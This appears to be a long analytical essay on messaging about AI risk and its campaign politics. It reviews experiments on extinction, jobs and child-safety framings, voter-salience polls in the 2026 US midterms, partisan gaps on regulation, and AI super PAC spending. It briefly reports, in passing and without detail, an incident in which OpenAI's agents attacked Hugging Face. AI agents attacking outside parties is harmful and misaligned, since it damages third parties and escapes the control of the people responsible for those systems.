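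Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They give three psychological reasons.

The first is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive, so they cling to what they already believe and dismiss the message.

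People also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every six months is 64 times as large after three years, but a person who assumes it grows by the same amount every six months expects it to be only seven times as large. A story in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems therefore feels unrealistic.

Finally, people engage more with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

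Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they infer all this from research on other subjects. They also discuss an apparent counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and influenced public opinion. They reply that many viewers remembered the Second World War and every schoolchild had seen pictures of Hiroshima. The example supports the third reason but weakens the first, because a film about nuclear war reminds people of death as forcefully as any warning about AI.

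Their main evidence that the warnings failed is that little happened afterwards. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the news covered the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian who had been talking to a chatbot. This contrast doesn't prove that the extinction message caused the lack of a movement. Nadel saw no mass demonstrations of any kind about AI, even though the news had also covered the threat to jobs.

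Trippenbach and colleagues also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time choosing the strongest and weakest reasons to act from four of the messages. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked existential risk fourth.

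This test measured how much people thought each message would move them, relative to the others. In each question, people picked one message as the strongest, which raised its score, and one as the weakest, which lowered its score. Some message therefore had to come last, even if all 18 would get people to sign a petition. There is also reason to doubt the winning message, because people in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain.

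Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The risks from AI include an attack with a weapon that AI helped design, so a group could warn of catastrophe without mentioning extinction.

Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI's dangers. Their co-authors work at the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They want governments to prevent catastrophe, so they have no obvious motive to criticize the extinction message, but they have a professional interest in the idea that better communication would solve the problem.

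In March 2026 Social Change Lab ran a British trial that came closer to measuring action. It randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, then scored their willingness to act on an index. Environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, according to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur. The extinction message did badly in both countries, but the job-loss message did much worse in Britain than in the American test. The two studies tested different sets of harms, and the American one had no environmental message.

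More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. That total covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show which message worked best. Nadel had planned eight groups. If the trial kept that number, each group had about 430 people, and chance alone could produce a gap of nearly six percentage points between two groups' signing rates. A score of 14 on the index also doesn't mean that people who read about extinction signed one-seventh as often, because the index isn't a count of signatures.

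The same essay cites real campaigns in support of the trial's results. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. A petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a petition takes much less time than attending a protest, and the signatories might not have objected to the same data centre in another state.

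### Whether extinction warnings persuade people

Experiments show that warnings of extinction change people's beliefs a little, so people do not simply dismiss reminders of death. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

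The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect appeared in the first and third experiments, though on a ten-point scale it was too weak to be reliable. This is evidence that most people don't reject such a message outright. But the participants had agreed to take a survey, so it doesn't show that people would choose to read the message.

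Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also rated AI's capacity for immediate harm 0.18 points higher. Only the second experiment produced a result in the other direction: people who read about extinction expected the impact of immediate harms to be 0.42 points smaller on a ten-point scale. That result was borderline statistically significant after correction for the many comparisons, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The results fit the Pulse survey, in which people who worried about AI ethics tended to worry about severe danger too.

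*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the human terms in which people describe AI, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against the idea that warnings about extinction distract individuals, but points out that it leaves open how the warnings affect funding and regulators' attention. Funding may differ because a foundation can't spend the same dollar twice, while a person can more easily worry about two things at once. Even if money for AI grew while people were talking about extinction, the talk may not have caused the growth. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear.

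A longer argument in person might do more than five headlines. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the results of identical surveys taken before and after the event. Kestin and Soares could match the two sets of answers for 89 people, about half of the audience.

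Among these 89 respondents, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Respondents chose from seven ranges, so the median could move only in large steps. Of the 89, 54 chose the same range both times. The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most.

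| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 points |

The survey also asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. But agreeing that something should be a priority is easier than ranking it above something else, and the survey did not ask whether people planned to donate or write to a politician.

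This audience was unusual. Only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same statement in a 2024 survey, and 70% of US voters had in a 2023 poll. People who choose to attend a talk about how everyone may die are probably more open to the idea than people who don't. Those who disliked the talk may have left before the second survey, and some who stayed may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though their answers were anonymous. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, and without a control group he could not tell how much of the change came from the arguments.

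Asking people whether they have changed their minds is even less reliable. In a small pilot experiment by Noah Wilson, participants spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risk, and 79% then said they were more concerned. People who have just read a warning can guess what answer the researcher expects. Hoes and Gilardi avoided this problem by comparing separate groups, and found a much smaller effect.

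The best argument for trying messages about extinction again is that recent news has made catastrophe seem more plausible. In July 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservatives and liberals, who recorded their reactions on a dial as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In a second round in August, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to them.

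Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, and it also changed other parts of the script, including adding an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. So the improvement may not be due to Hugging Face alone. Still, Trippenbach and colleagues would predict it, because they argue that people judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example. Their test and the British trial both took place before the attack, and extinction might rank higher in either if someone repeated it now.

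### Better names for the same work

A group can also keep its aims and change what it calls them. Many effective altruists have defended work on AI risk through longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority of our time. Rethink Priorities showed about 2,100 US adults the names of several such ideas, descriptions of them, or both, and longtermism did badly in all three cases. In the British survey where AI safety had an average rating of 6.00 out of 7, longtermism averaged 4.75, and the probability of superiority was about 0.78 in favour of AI safety.

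An AI-safety group loses little by leaving longtermism out of its appeals. A donor who cares only about her grandchildren has plenty of reason to want AI to be safe, even without a view about people living thousands of years from now.

These studies measured liking, which is different from belief, priority or action. Liking doesn't predict curiosity very well either. For example, British respondents liked pandemic preparedness about as much as AI safety but were much less interested in learning more about it, perhaps because they felt they had heard enough during Covid-19.

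Small changes of wording can matter too. *Framing EA* (Moss, 2025) describes a test of possible taglines for effective altruism's website on 1,453 US adults. Taglines with the phrase "doing good better" won less support and made fewer people want to learn more. A second test, on 1,006 people, compared otherwise identical taglines, and "doing the most good" clearly won. These results are useful for designing a home page, but a visitor who reads on is still far from donating.

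### From a persuasive message to a donation

The FarmKind experiment on appeals for farmed animals shows that a message can persuade people without leading them to act. Elsey and Moss tested two messages. Both raised people's rating of what a $25 monthly donation could achieve by about 0.7 points out of 10, and very slightly raised interest in donating within three months. But neither reliably increased the share who wanted a link to information about the charities.

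Elsey and Moss don't give this last result much weight. The offer came after a delay, and they made it unpersuasive so that participants wouldn't feel pressure to do more unpaid work. A real appeal would put a donation button directly under the message. The experiment might also have missed a small increase that would still matter to a charity.

People rated the message that they didn't have to change their diet slightly less compelling than the other message, by 0.3 to 0.4 points. FarmKind now mostly keeps diet off its home page but still sees a use for the message, because podcast hosts find it more interesting. A message that persuades 10% fewer of the people who hear it is still the better choice if it reaches twice as many people.

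Extinction may have the same advantage over jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves call the Center for AI Safety's statement the most successful effort so far to get public and media attention. Their test couldn't measure this advantage because it showed respondents each of the six themes equally often, which newspapers have no reason to do.

Messages can change where real money goes. In *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, 1,949 Americans divided $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation. Compared with a control conversation, a written message from an AI model raised donations to the malaria charity by 28.7%, and a dialogue with the model raised them by 45.9%. But the participants were dividing a dollar already set aside for charity. Persuading Ruth, the imagined teacher in Ohio, to give $50 of her own money would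 be harder. A malaria charity can also tell her how many nets her money buys.

A much larger experiment suggests that the size of the problem may not motivate donors. In *Do appeals to donor benefits raise more money*, researchers worked with a state programme in Alaska to test appeals on 540,000 residents. Compared with the control group, residents told that giving would make them feel good were 4.5% more likely to give and gave 20% more. An appeal about the benefit to recipients had no effect on average donations. AI-safety groups usually make the second kind of appeal, warning of extinction rather than telling donors that giving will make them feel good.

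No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured real donations to AI-safety work. An organisation with a large mailing list could run one cheaply by randomly assigning each subscriber a letter about extinction, jobs or children, and comparing how much each letter raises. It would need to track donations for at least a year, since the letter that attracts the most donors at first may not attract those who keep giving.

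### More supporters, but for what?

Suppose a group sends 1,000 people a letter about jobs and another 1,000 a letter about extinction. The jobs letter brings in 50 donors and the extinction letter brings in 20. A year later, the group asks all 70 donors to pay for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. If 8 of the jobs letter's donors and 12 of the extinction letter's donors agree, the extinction letter was better for that research, even though it brought in fewer donors at first. The other 42 donors who answered the jobs letter might have preferred a charity that retrains workers.

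The mismatch is probably smaller in politics. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which could also help to prevent a catastrophe. Because a law covers the same systems whatever made people demand it, a lobbyist has less reason to care why someone joined than a fundraiser, who is seeking donations to one organisation.

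*extinction risk is not the right first sentence* offers Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. Public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a girl who had seen harmful content on Instagram, helped bring about a law that went far beyond her case, and ministers have since extended it to AI chatbots. But these measures all concern what people see and share online. Checking how a chatbot talks to a suicidal teenager doesn't show a regulator whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

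Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the process could stop at age limits for chatbots. Ruth might sign a petition for such a limit because of her grandson, see it become law, and reasonably conclude that Congress had dealt with the problem. Campaigners who had hoped she would go on to worry about catastrophic risk would then have to start persuading her again.

In Engagious' first round of tests, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems and a way to switch them off in a crisis. If the country as a whole responds the same way, a campaign for those policies could do without warnings about extinction, though a charity raising money for research on extinction risk would still need them.

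A message can win support and still be false. The polling firm Blue Rose Research tested a political advertisement claiming that AI "is projected to eliminate 75 percent of our jobs" within five years. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that the number has no credible basis in research. An AI-safety group would be especially unwise to use this claim, because such a group asks people to believe in a danger they can't see for themselves. If most people still have jobs in five years, those who saw the ad will have less reason to trust the group about extinction.

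Even true messages can misrepresent a group's aims. After Moss published his taglines, one reader, David Manheim, questioned whether short-term appeal was the right basis for choosing a message. Moss replied that he thought "the most good" was at least as accurate as "doing good better", and that a tagline may mainly affect whether people read the rest of the page. Manheim called this reasonable, but still objected that "the most good" was the wrong goal for effective altruism, however well it polled. Moss's defence works for a five-word tagline on a website, but it is less convincing for a fundraising letter about jobs, because many donors will read nothing else before they give.

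Engagious recommends combining the messages by beginning with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, going on to Hugging Face, and only then bringing up catastrophe. This tells people what the group is really worried about, and Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that hearing about catastrophe wouldn't make them care less about present problems. But Engagious' participants had agreed to listen to the whole script. Many people who get a letter will stop after the first paragraph, and if that paragraph is about jobs, they will think they are giving to a jobs charity.

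## How much AI counts when people vote

A campaign can convince people that AI is dangerous without changing how they vote. Voters have opinions on dozens of issues but usually only two serious candidates to choose from, so they have to set most of those opinions aside when they vote. Ruth, the imagined teacher in Ohio, is concerned about AI, but the issue has low salience for her because she votes based on prices and health care.

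Polls in 2026 differed widely on how much AI mattered to American voters. In May, Navigator Research surveyed 1,500 likely voters in districts that either party could win, and 1% picked AI as the top priority for Congress (*Congressional Battleground Issues Survey*, 2026). In the spring, Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported that AI came 29th out of 39 issues in a ranking by the polling firm Blue Rose Research. In November, 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* (2026).

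Two more polls let people answer in their own words. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,554 adults, including 2,779 registered voters. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) reports a survey of 1,146 adults on what Americans wanted from the government in the coming year.

| Poll | Question | Result for AI |
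|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, December 2025 | Up to five problems for the government to work on, in the respondent's own words | Not in the top ten, so 13% at most |
| Blue Rose Research, reported in spring 2026 | Importance of 39 issues | 29th |
| Navigator Research, May 2026 | Most important issue for Congress, from a list of 23 | 1%, or 2% with second choices |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Top two issues | 6% |
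| Daniller and colleagues, July 2026 | The one issue voters most want candidates to talk about, in their own words | Less than 4% |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | How much of a factor AI and data centres were | 56% crucial or major |

### Choosing one issue

Most of the spread in poll results comes from the questions. Suppose every voter in a district bases 50% of their decision on prices, 30% on health care and 20% on AI. If a pollster asks for the most important issue, or the top two, AI gets 0%. If the pollster asks whether AI is a factor, it could get 100%. Even though every voter answered honestly, readers couldn't tell from these results that AI's actual weight was 20%.

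Navigator's list also let voters with AI-related concerns choose a different issue. Those who blamed a data centre for their electricity bill could choose "inflation and the cost of living", which came first with 16%. Those who distrusted the industry's influence in Washington could choose government corruption, at 15%. Education, abortion, housing, taxes and foreign affairs each got 1%, the same as AI, so a share that low doesn't necessarily mean Americans don't care about an issue.

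One per cent of 1,500 people is 15, or anywhere from 8 to 22 allowing for rounding. This makes the question nearly useless for tracking whether AI is becoming more important, because AI's share could double without our being able to tell the change from chance.

The Blue Rose ranking agrees with Navigator's result, although it sounds more favourable to AI than Navigator's 1%. Blue Rose ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues. Once second choices are included, AI tied for 16th to 19th among Navigator's 23 issues, so it was about three-quarters of the way down both lists. Gizmodo's report emphasises that AI had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion. In Navigator's poll, AI was a point ahead of gun violence, level with abortion and a point behind climate change. With numbers this small, that is about as close to the same order as could be expected.

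Gizmodo also reports that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the past year. That is better evidence of a trend than of AI's weight in an election, because the fastest-rising issue can still decide few votes. The rankings also don't show how far apart issues are, so the issue in 29th place could be almost tied with the one in 20th or a long way behind it.

The Argument found that 6% of voters named AI, three times Navigator's 2%, although both polls counted two choices per voter and took place within a month of each other. The Argument polled registered voters nationwide, while Navigator polled likely voters in contested districts and asked specifically about Congress. The four-point difference matters little to a candidate when 30% of Navigator's voters named inflation.

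### Answering without a list

An open question is the better test of whether an issue comes to mind, because the pollster doesn't mention the issue first. In the Pew survey, 29% of registered voters most wanted candidates to talk about the economy, including 15% who mentioned the cost of living. Government ethics and reform came next at 9%, followed by immigration at 7% and health care at 5%.

Pew's published list leaves out every answer below 4%, so AI could have been anywhere from close to zero to 3%. The listed answers add up to 58%, and the other 42% of voters gave a less common answer or none. Answers were so spread out that even 3% would have been a respectable share, just behind foreign policy and Donald Trump at 4% each.

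AP-NORC's poll let people list five problems, which made them more likely to mention AI. Taxes came tenth at 13%, so up to one in eight people could have mentioned AI without putting it in the top ten. The poll, from December 2025, also predates most of this year's alarming news about AI.

Sorting answers by topic can also hide concern about AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 14% mentioned unemployment or jobs. Someone who wrote "jobs" because she expected a chatbot to replace her would be in that 14%, but the results wouldn't show that AI was the reason. Open questions therefore probably understate how many people's priorities involve AI, though they are a fair measure of how many think of AI as an issue in itself.

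### Asking about AI directly

The exit poll's 56% combines the 23% of voters who said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress with the 33% who said they were a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The 23% is the better starting point for estimating how many votes AI might have decided.

Voters could call AI "crucial" without putting it ahead of anything else, because they could rate every issue on the questionnaire that highly. About nine in ten called the cost of living crucial or major, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026), a story by the Associated Press (AP). CBS News (2026) reported that roughly nine in ten said government corruption was a major factor. Together with the 56% for AI, these shares add up to about 236%, so the average voter put more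 than two of the three issues in the top categories.

The exit poll shows how much the question format matters, because voters also had to pick their most important issue. About four in ten chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left about three in ten for all other issues, including immigration, which came second among people voting Republican. Whether or not AI was on the list, its share must have been far below 56%.

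Some voters also give higher ratings to most issues. Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that Democrats placed greater importance than Republicans on most issues in Gallup's pre-election survey, as they did on most causes in Pulse. Hartig (2026) reports in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* that 84% of registered voters in an autumn Pew survey called the economy very important to their vote. Only 29% had brought it up unprompted in July, and the gap is probably due more to how the question was asked than to a change in the economy's importance.

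Some of the difference between May's 1% and November's 56% could reflect a real change in opinion. Between those months, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, AI researchers issued their warnings, and candidates campaigned against data centres. But in an AP-NORC survey just before the election, the economy and living costs still ranked well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Free Press Journal reported that a Marquette poll in Wisconsin also found strong opposition to data centres, but the issue ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

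Several news organisations published similar exit poll figures, but these may all come from one poll. In 2025, the research company SSRS ran a single voter poll for ABC, AP, CBS, CNN, Fox and NBC (CBS News, 2025). If they shared a poll again in 2026, NBC's 23% and the AP's "about one-quarter" come from the same answers, so one does not confirm the other.

### Bills, jobs or loss of control

News reports disagree on what the exit poll asked about. Free Press Journal describes the factor as "AI and data centers", Nazzaro and Frazin as data centers, and the AP as AI. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) calls it "AI data centers". The wording strongly affects how well the 56% serves as evidence about AI risk.

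Suppose Ruth expects a proposed data centre near her town to raise her electricity bill. An interviewer outside her polling place asks how much AI and data centres affected her vote, and she calls them a major factor. She also believes that AI could threaten humankind, but she would have given the same answer if she thought AI was harmless.

Opponents of data centres have many such reasons. In August 2026 a group of survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults about the subject, and 65% opposed building data centres in their communities. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), which the researchers wrote, breaks down the explanations that respondents gave in their own words:

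| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Noise and other effects on quality of life | 15% |
| Broad distrust of AI and the industry | 13% |
| Higher utility costs | 10% |

The 13% is the only group that could include people who fear losing control of AI, but it also includes people who distrust AI for any other reason. One person in that group wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is close to what AI-safety groups want. Others may have been thinking of privacy or of the billionaires who own the companies.

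Only 10% mentioned utility costs, which is surprising given how often politicians did. People usually write down the first reason they think of, so more than 10% may care about their bills. But in Navigator's poll, only 16% counted utilities among their two biggest cost problems, compared with 44% for groceries and 42% for gasoline and transportation.

Dislike of data centres is linked to dislike of AI, though. CBS News found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. Some people probably oppose data centres because they are the only part of the AI industry that a town council can refuse. Others may have started to dislike AI when someone proposed a data centre nearby.

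After the election, campaigners explained the vote in ways that suited their own causes. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represented voters' fear of "being replaced by AI", as well as rising energy prices. Lori Lodes, president of the environmental group Climate Power, said the issue "really defined affordability". Both could be right about some voters, but neither offered a way to tell how many.

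The evidence that people worry about jobs is stronger. Cygnal (2026), a Republican polling firm, found in February that 62% of voters thought AI eliminated more jobs than it created, and 9% thought the opposite. Blue Rose found that nearly four in five people were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI. But these polls measure concern, and people in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups rarely linked AI's threat to their jobs with politics.

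The evidence that concerns about AI changed votes is weakest for loss of control. In The Argument's poll, people who thought AI would probably cause human extinction were hardly more likely than others to put AI among their top two issues. The poll predates the summer's attack and the September warnings, so the link may have strengthened by November. A pollster could find out by asking a random third of voters how much data centres affected their vote, another third about AI and jobs, and the rest about AI escaping human control.

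### Whether a factor changes a vote

Even voters who sincerely call an issue a major factor may not vote differently because of it. Good Morning America (2025) reported that in New Jersey's 2025 election for governor, about six in ten voters called electricity costs a major problem where they lived, and these voters split roughly evenly between the two candidates. An issue moves votes between candidates only if voters think one candidate would handle it better.

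In July 2026 few Americans saw such a difference on AI. When Daniller and colleagues asked which party people agreed with on AI policy, 22% said the Democrats, 23% the Republicans and 51% neither. That was the highest "neither" share among the survey's twelve policy areas, and the budget deficit was next at 33%. Some of the 51% may have thought both parties were too soft on AI companies, while others probably didn't know where the parties stood. Either way, someone who cared most about AI would have had trouble choosing a party to vote for.

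Data centres gave voters a clearer choice, because many Democratic candidates made opposing them a theme of their campaigns. Among opponents of data centres in the August survey, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Some of that gap arises because Democrats were more likely to oppose data centres (76%, compared with 52% of Republicans). But the researchers still found a link between opposing data centres and planning to vote Democratic after controlling for party, ideology and demographics.

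The link could run in the other direction. A voter who had already chosen the Democratic candidate because of gas prices might hear the candidate attack data centres and come to agree. A survey taken at one moment can't rule this out. Most Republicans in the exit poll also opposed a local data centre but voted Republican anyway.

An experiment could measure the effect more directly. Researchers would show each voter pairs of imaginary candidates whose party and positions on taxes, health care and AI varied at random, and ask which one they would vote for. If candidates who wanted mandatory safety tests won 52% of the choices and those who opposed them won 48%, supporting the tests rather than opposing them would be worth about four points, other things being equal. The effect would be smaller in a real election, since many voters would never learn the candidates' positions on AI.

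### Popular policies without pressure

When an issue has low salience, politicians may not need to pass even a popular policy on it. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 70,000 support a bill that would make AI companies test their models, 20,000 oppose it and 10,000 have no opinion. Only 1% of the supporters would turn against their representative over the bill, but 5% of the opponents would, perhaps because they work in the industry. She would lose 1,000 votes by voting for the bill and 700 by voting against it. This gives her a reason to oppose a bill that her constituents favour by more than three to one, even before counting any money that AI companies might spend on the race.

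Even if everyone with no opinion were persuaded to support the bill, it would have 80,000 supporters and she would lose 800 votes by opposing it, still fewer than 1,000. But if the share of the original supporters who would vote on the issue rose from 1% to 2%, she would lose 1,400. An AI-safety group that wants the bill to pass may therefore get more from finding 700 people who would vote on the issue than from winning over 10,000 supporters who mostly wouldn't.

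Her calculation depends on what she thinks voters care about, and she learns much of that from her staff. In Punchbowl News' April 2026 survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, senior congressional staff chose the three issues they expected to matter most to Americans in the midterms. Of these staff, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, 74% the economy, and 6% AI and data centres, with almost no difference between the parties.

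The staff were predicting the country's top three issues, so comparing that 6% with Navigator's 1% doesn't show that they overestimated the public's interest in AI. If AI wasn't one of the top three, the correct share was zero, even if millions of people planned to vote on it. The survey does suggest that in April few offices expected to lose votes over AI.

Salience can also change much faster than opinion. In AP-NORC's polls, the share of people who named abortion or women's rights as a priority for the government rose from 2% in 2020, before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, to 16% at the end of 2024, then fell to 4% a year later. Americans' views on abortion didn't change that much. If a representative votes against safety tests while few voters are paying attention, an accident could make the vote matter later, and an opponent would remind people of it.

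Low salience can sometimes help a bill. When neither party is identified with an issue, members of both can support the same measure without seeming to side with the other party, and leaders can add it to a larger bill that has to pass. But the same lack of attention makes it easier for companies to weaken the measure, because few voters will notice.

A ballot measure avoids competition between issues because people vote on it separately from the candidates. A voter can choose a Senate candidate because of health care and also vote to keep a data centre out of her county, without thinking that data centres matter more than health care. Voters in several states had that choice in November 2026. The United States has no national ballot measures, so their votes could influence federal rules on testing AI models only through the choice of candidates, who also took positions on many other issues.

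## Support for regulation and the 2026 US elections

Candidates for Congress in 2026 could promise stricter rules for AI without offending most voters in either party. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that closed on October 5, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter rules. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll a week later, two-thirds of adults thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 22% thought it was doing about the right amount, The Pulse of NH reported.

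Support is lower when the question proposes a greater restriction on AI development. In September 2025, 80% of adults told Gallup that the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, as Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. In a CNBC poll of registered voters, 52% wanted to pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules and 32% wanted development to continue, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Still, 52% is high support for a measure as drastic as a pause.

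As Engagious' tests suggested, people can want such rules without fearing a catastrophe.

### Whether AI risk is still non-partisan

In early 2025 Democrats and Republicans gave AI risk about the same rating as a cause, but by October 2026 they differed on most questions about AI. The top row of the table comes from the Reuters/Ipsos poll and the other rows from the ABC poll.

| Answer in October 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
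|---|---|---|---|
| Support stricter rules for AI | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| The federal government does too little to regulate AI | 80% | 54% | 26 |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| High risk of people losing the ability to decide without AI | 68% | 55% | 13 |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| Oppose a new data centre in their community | 81% | 58% | 23 |

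The partisan gap on extinction risk is one of the smaller ones in percentage points, but it is large relative to the third of adults who see a high risk. Democrats are about 1.7 times as likely as Republicans to see a high risk of extinction, but only 1.3 times as likely to want stricter rules.

This doesn't prove that the parties have moved apart since early 2025, because Pulse asked how important the cause was, not how likely the disaster was. YouGov's polls are better evidence because they repeated their questions, and they showed that concern about extinction had risen since 2023 among liberals but not among conservatives. In April 2026 Americans were about equally likely to trust Democrats and Republicans on AI. By October, 26% trusted Democrats and 19% trusted Republicans, while 49% trusted neither.

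Late in 2025, concern about AI still looked non-partisan. Gold cites a Pew survey in which nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That November, Weigel wrote in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025) that worries about AI had no "anchor in one party".

Donald Trump is a likely reason for the change, since he sided with the industry and called warnings about AI a "hoax". Among Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement, 80% approved of how he was handling AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. Saying that the federal government does too little is also a criticism of his administration, which may be why the gap is wider on that question than on stricter rules. If loyalty to Trump explains much of the division, it could shrink or even reverse under a Democratic president.

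AI risk is probably more partisan than it was in early 2025, but Republican voters still don't mostly oppose action on it. In September's Politico poll, people on the left and the right were equally likely to think that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. A Republican politician can also defy Trump on AI and still win office. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Utah lawmaker, to drop an AI transparency bill. He instead spent months criticising the industry's political spending and won election to the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

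### The two networks and their money

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the elections. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates. Public First, which Anthropic partly funds, favours stricter rules. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that would override state laws. Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

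Soon after the election, NDTV Profit reported these totals:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Winners | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

Two of Leading the Future's 48 races were still undecided, so its final number of winners could be as high as 43.

The spending figures are less certain. Public First reported its $63 million figure itself. CNBC's count of federal filings up to October 20, relayed by UA.News, shows $39 million for groups that favour stronger safeguards and about $34 million for the Leading the Future network. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, a tracker run by the writer Molly White shows that all AI super PACs together spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. That is less than the $117 million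 total of the networks' headline figures.

Some of the $38 million difference went to other contests. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. Transfers between committees may explain more of the difference. By October 14 Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.2 million, but $47 million of that went to other committees, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. Adding those transfers to the advertisements they paid for counts the same money twice. The filings are therefore a safer guide to what each side spent on congressional candidates. Spending in the filings was much more even than the donors' original pledges, which included the $140 million in commitments that Leading the Future had announced.

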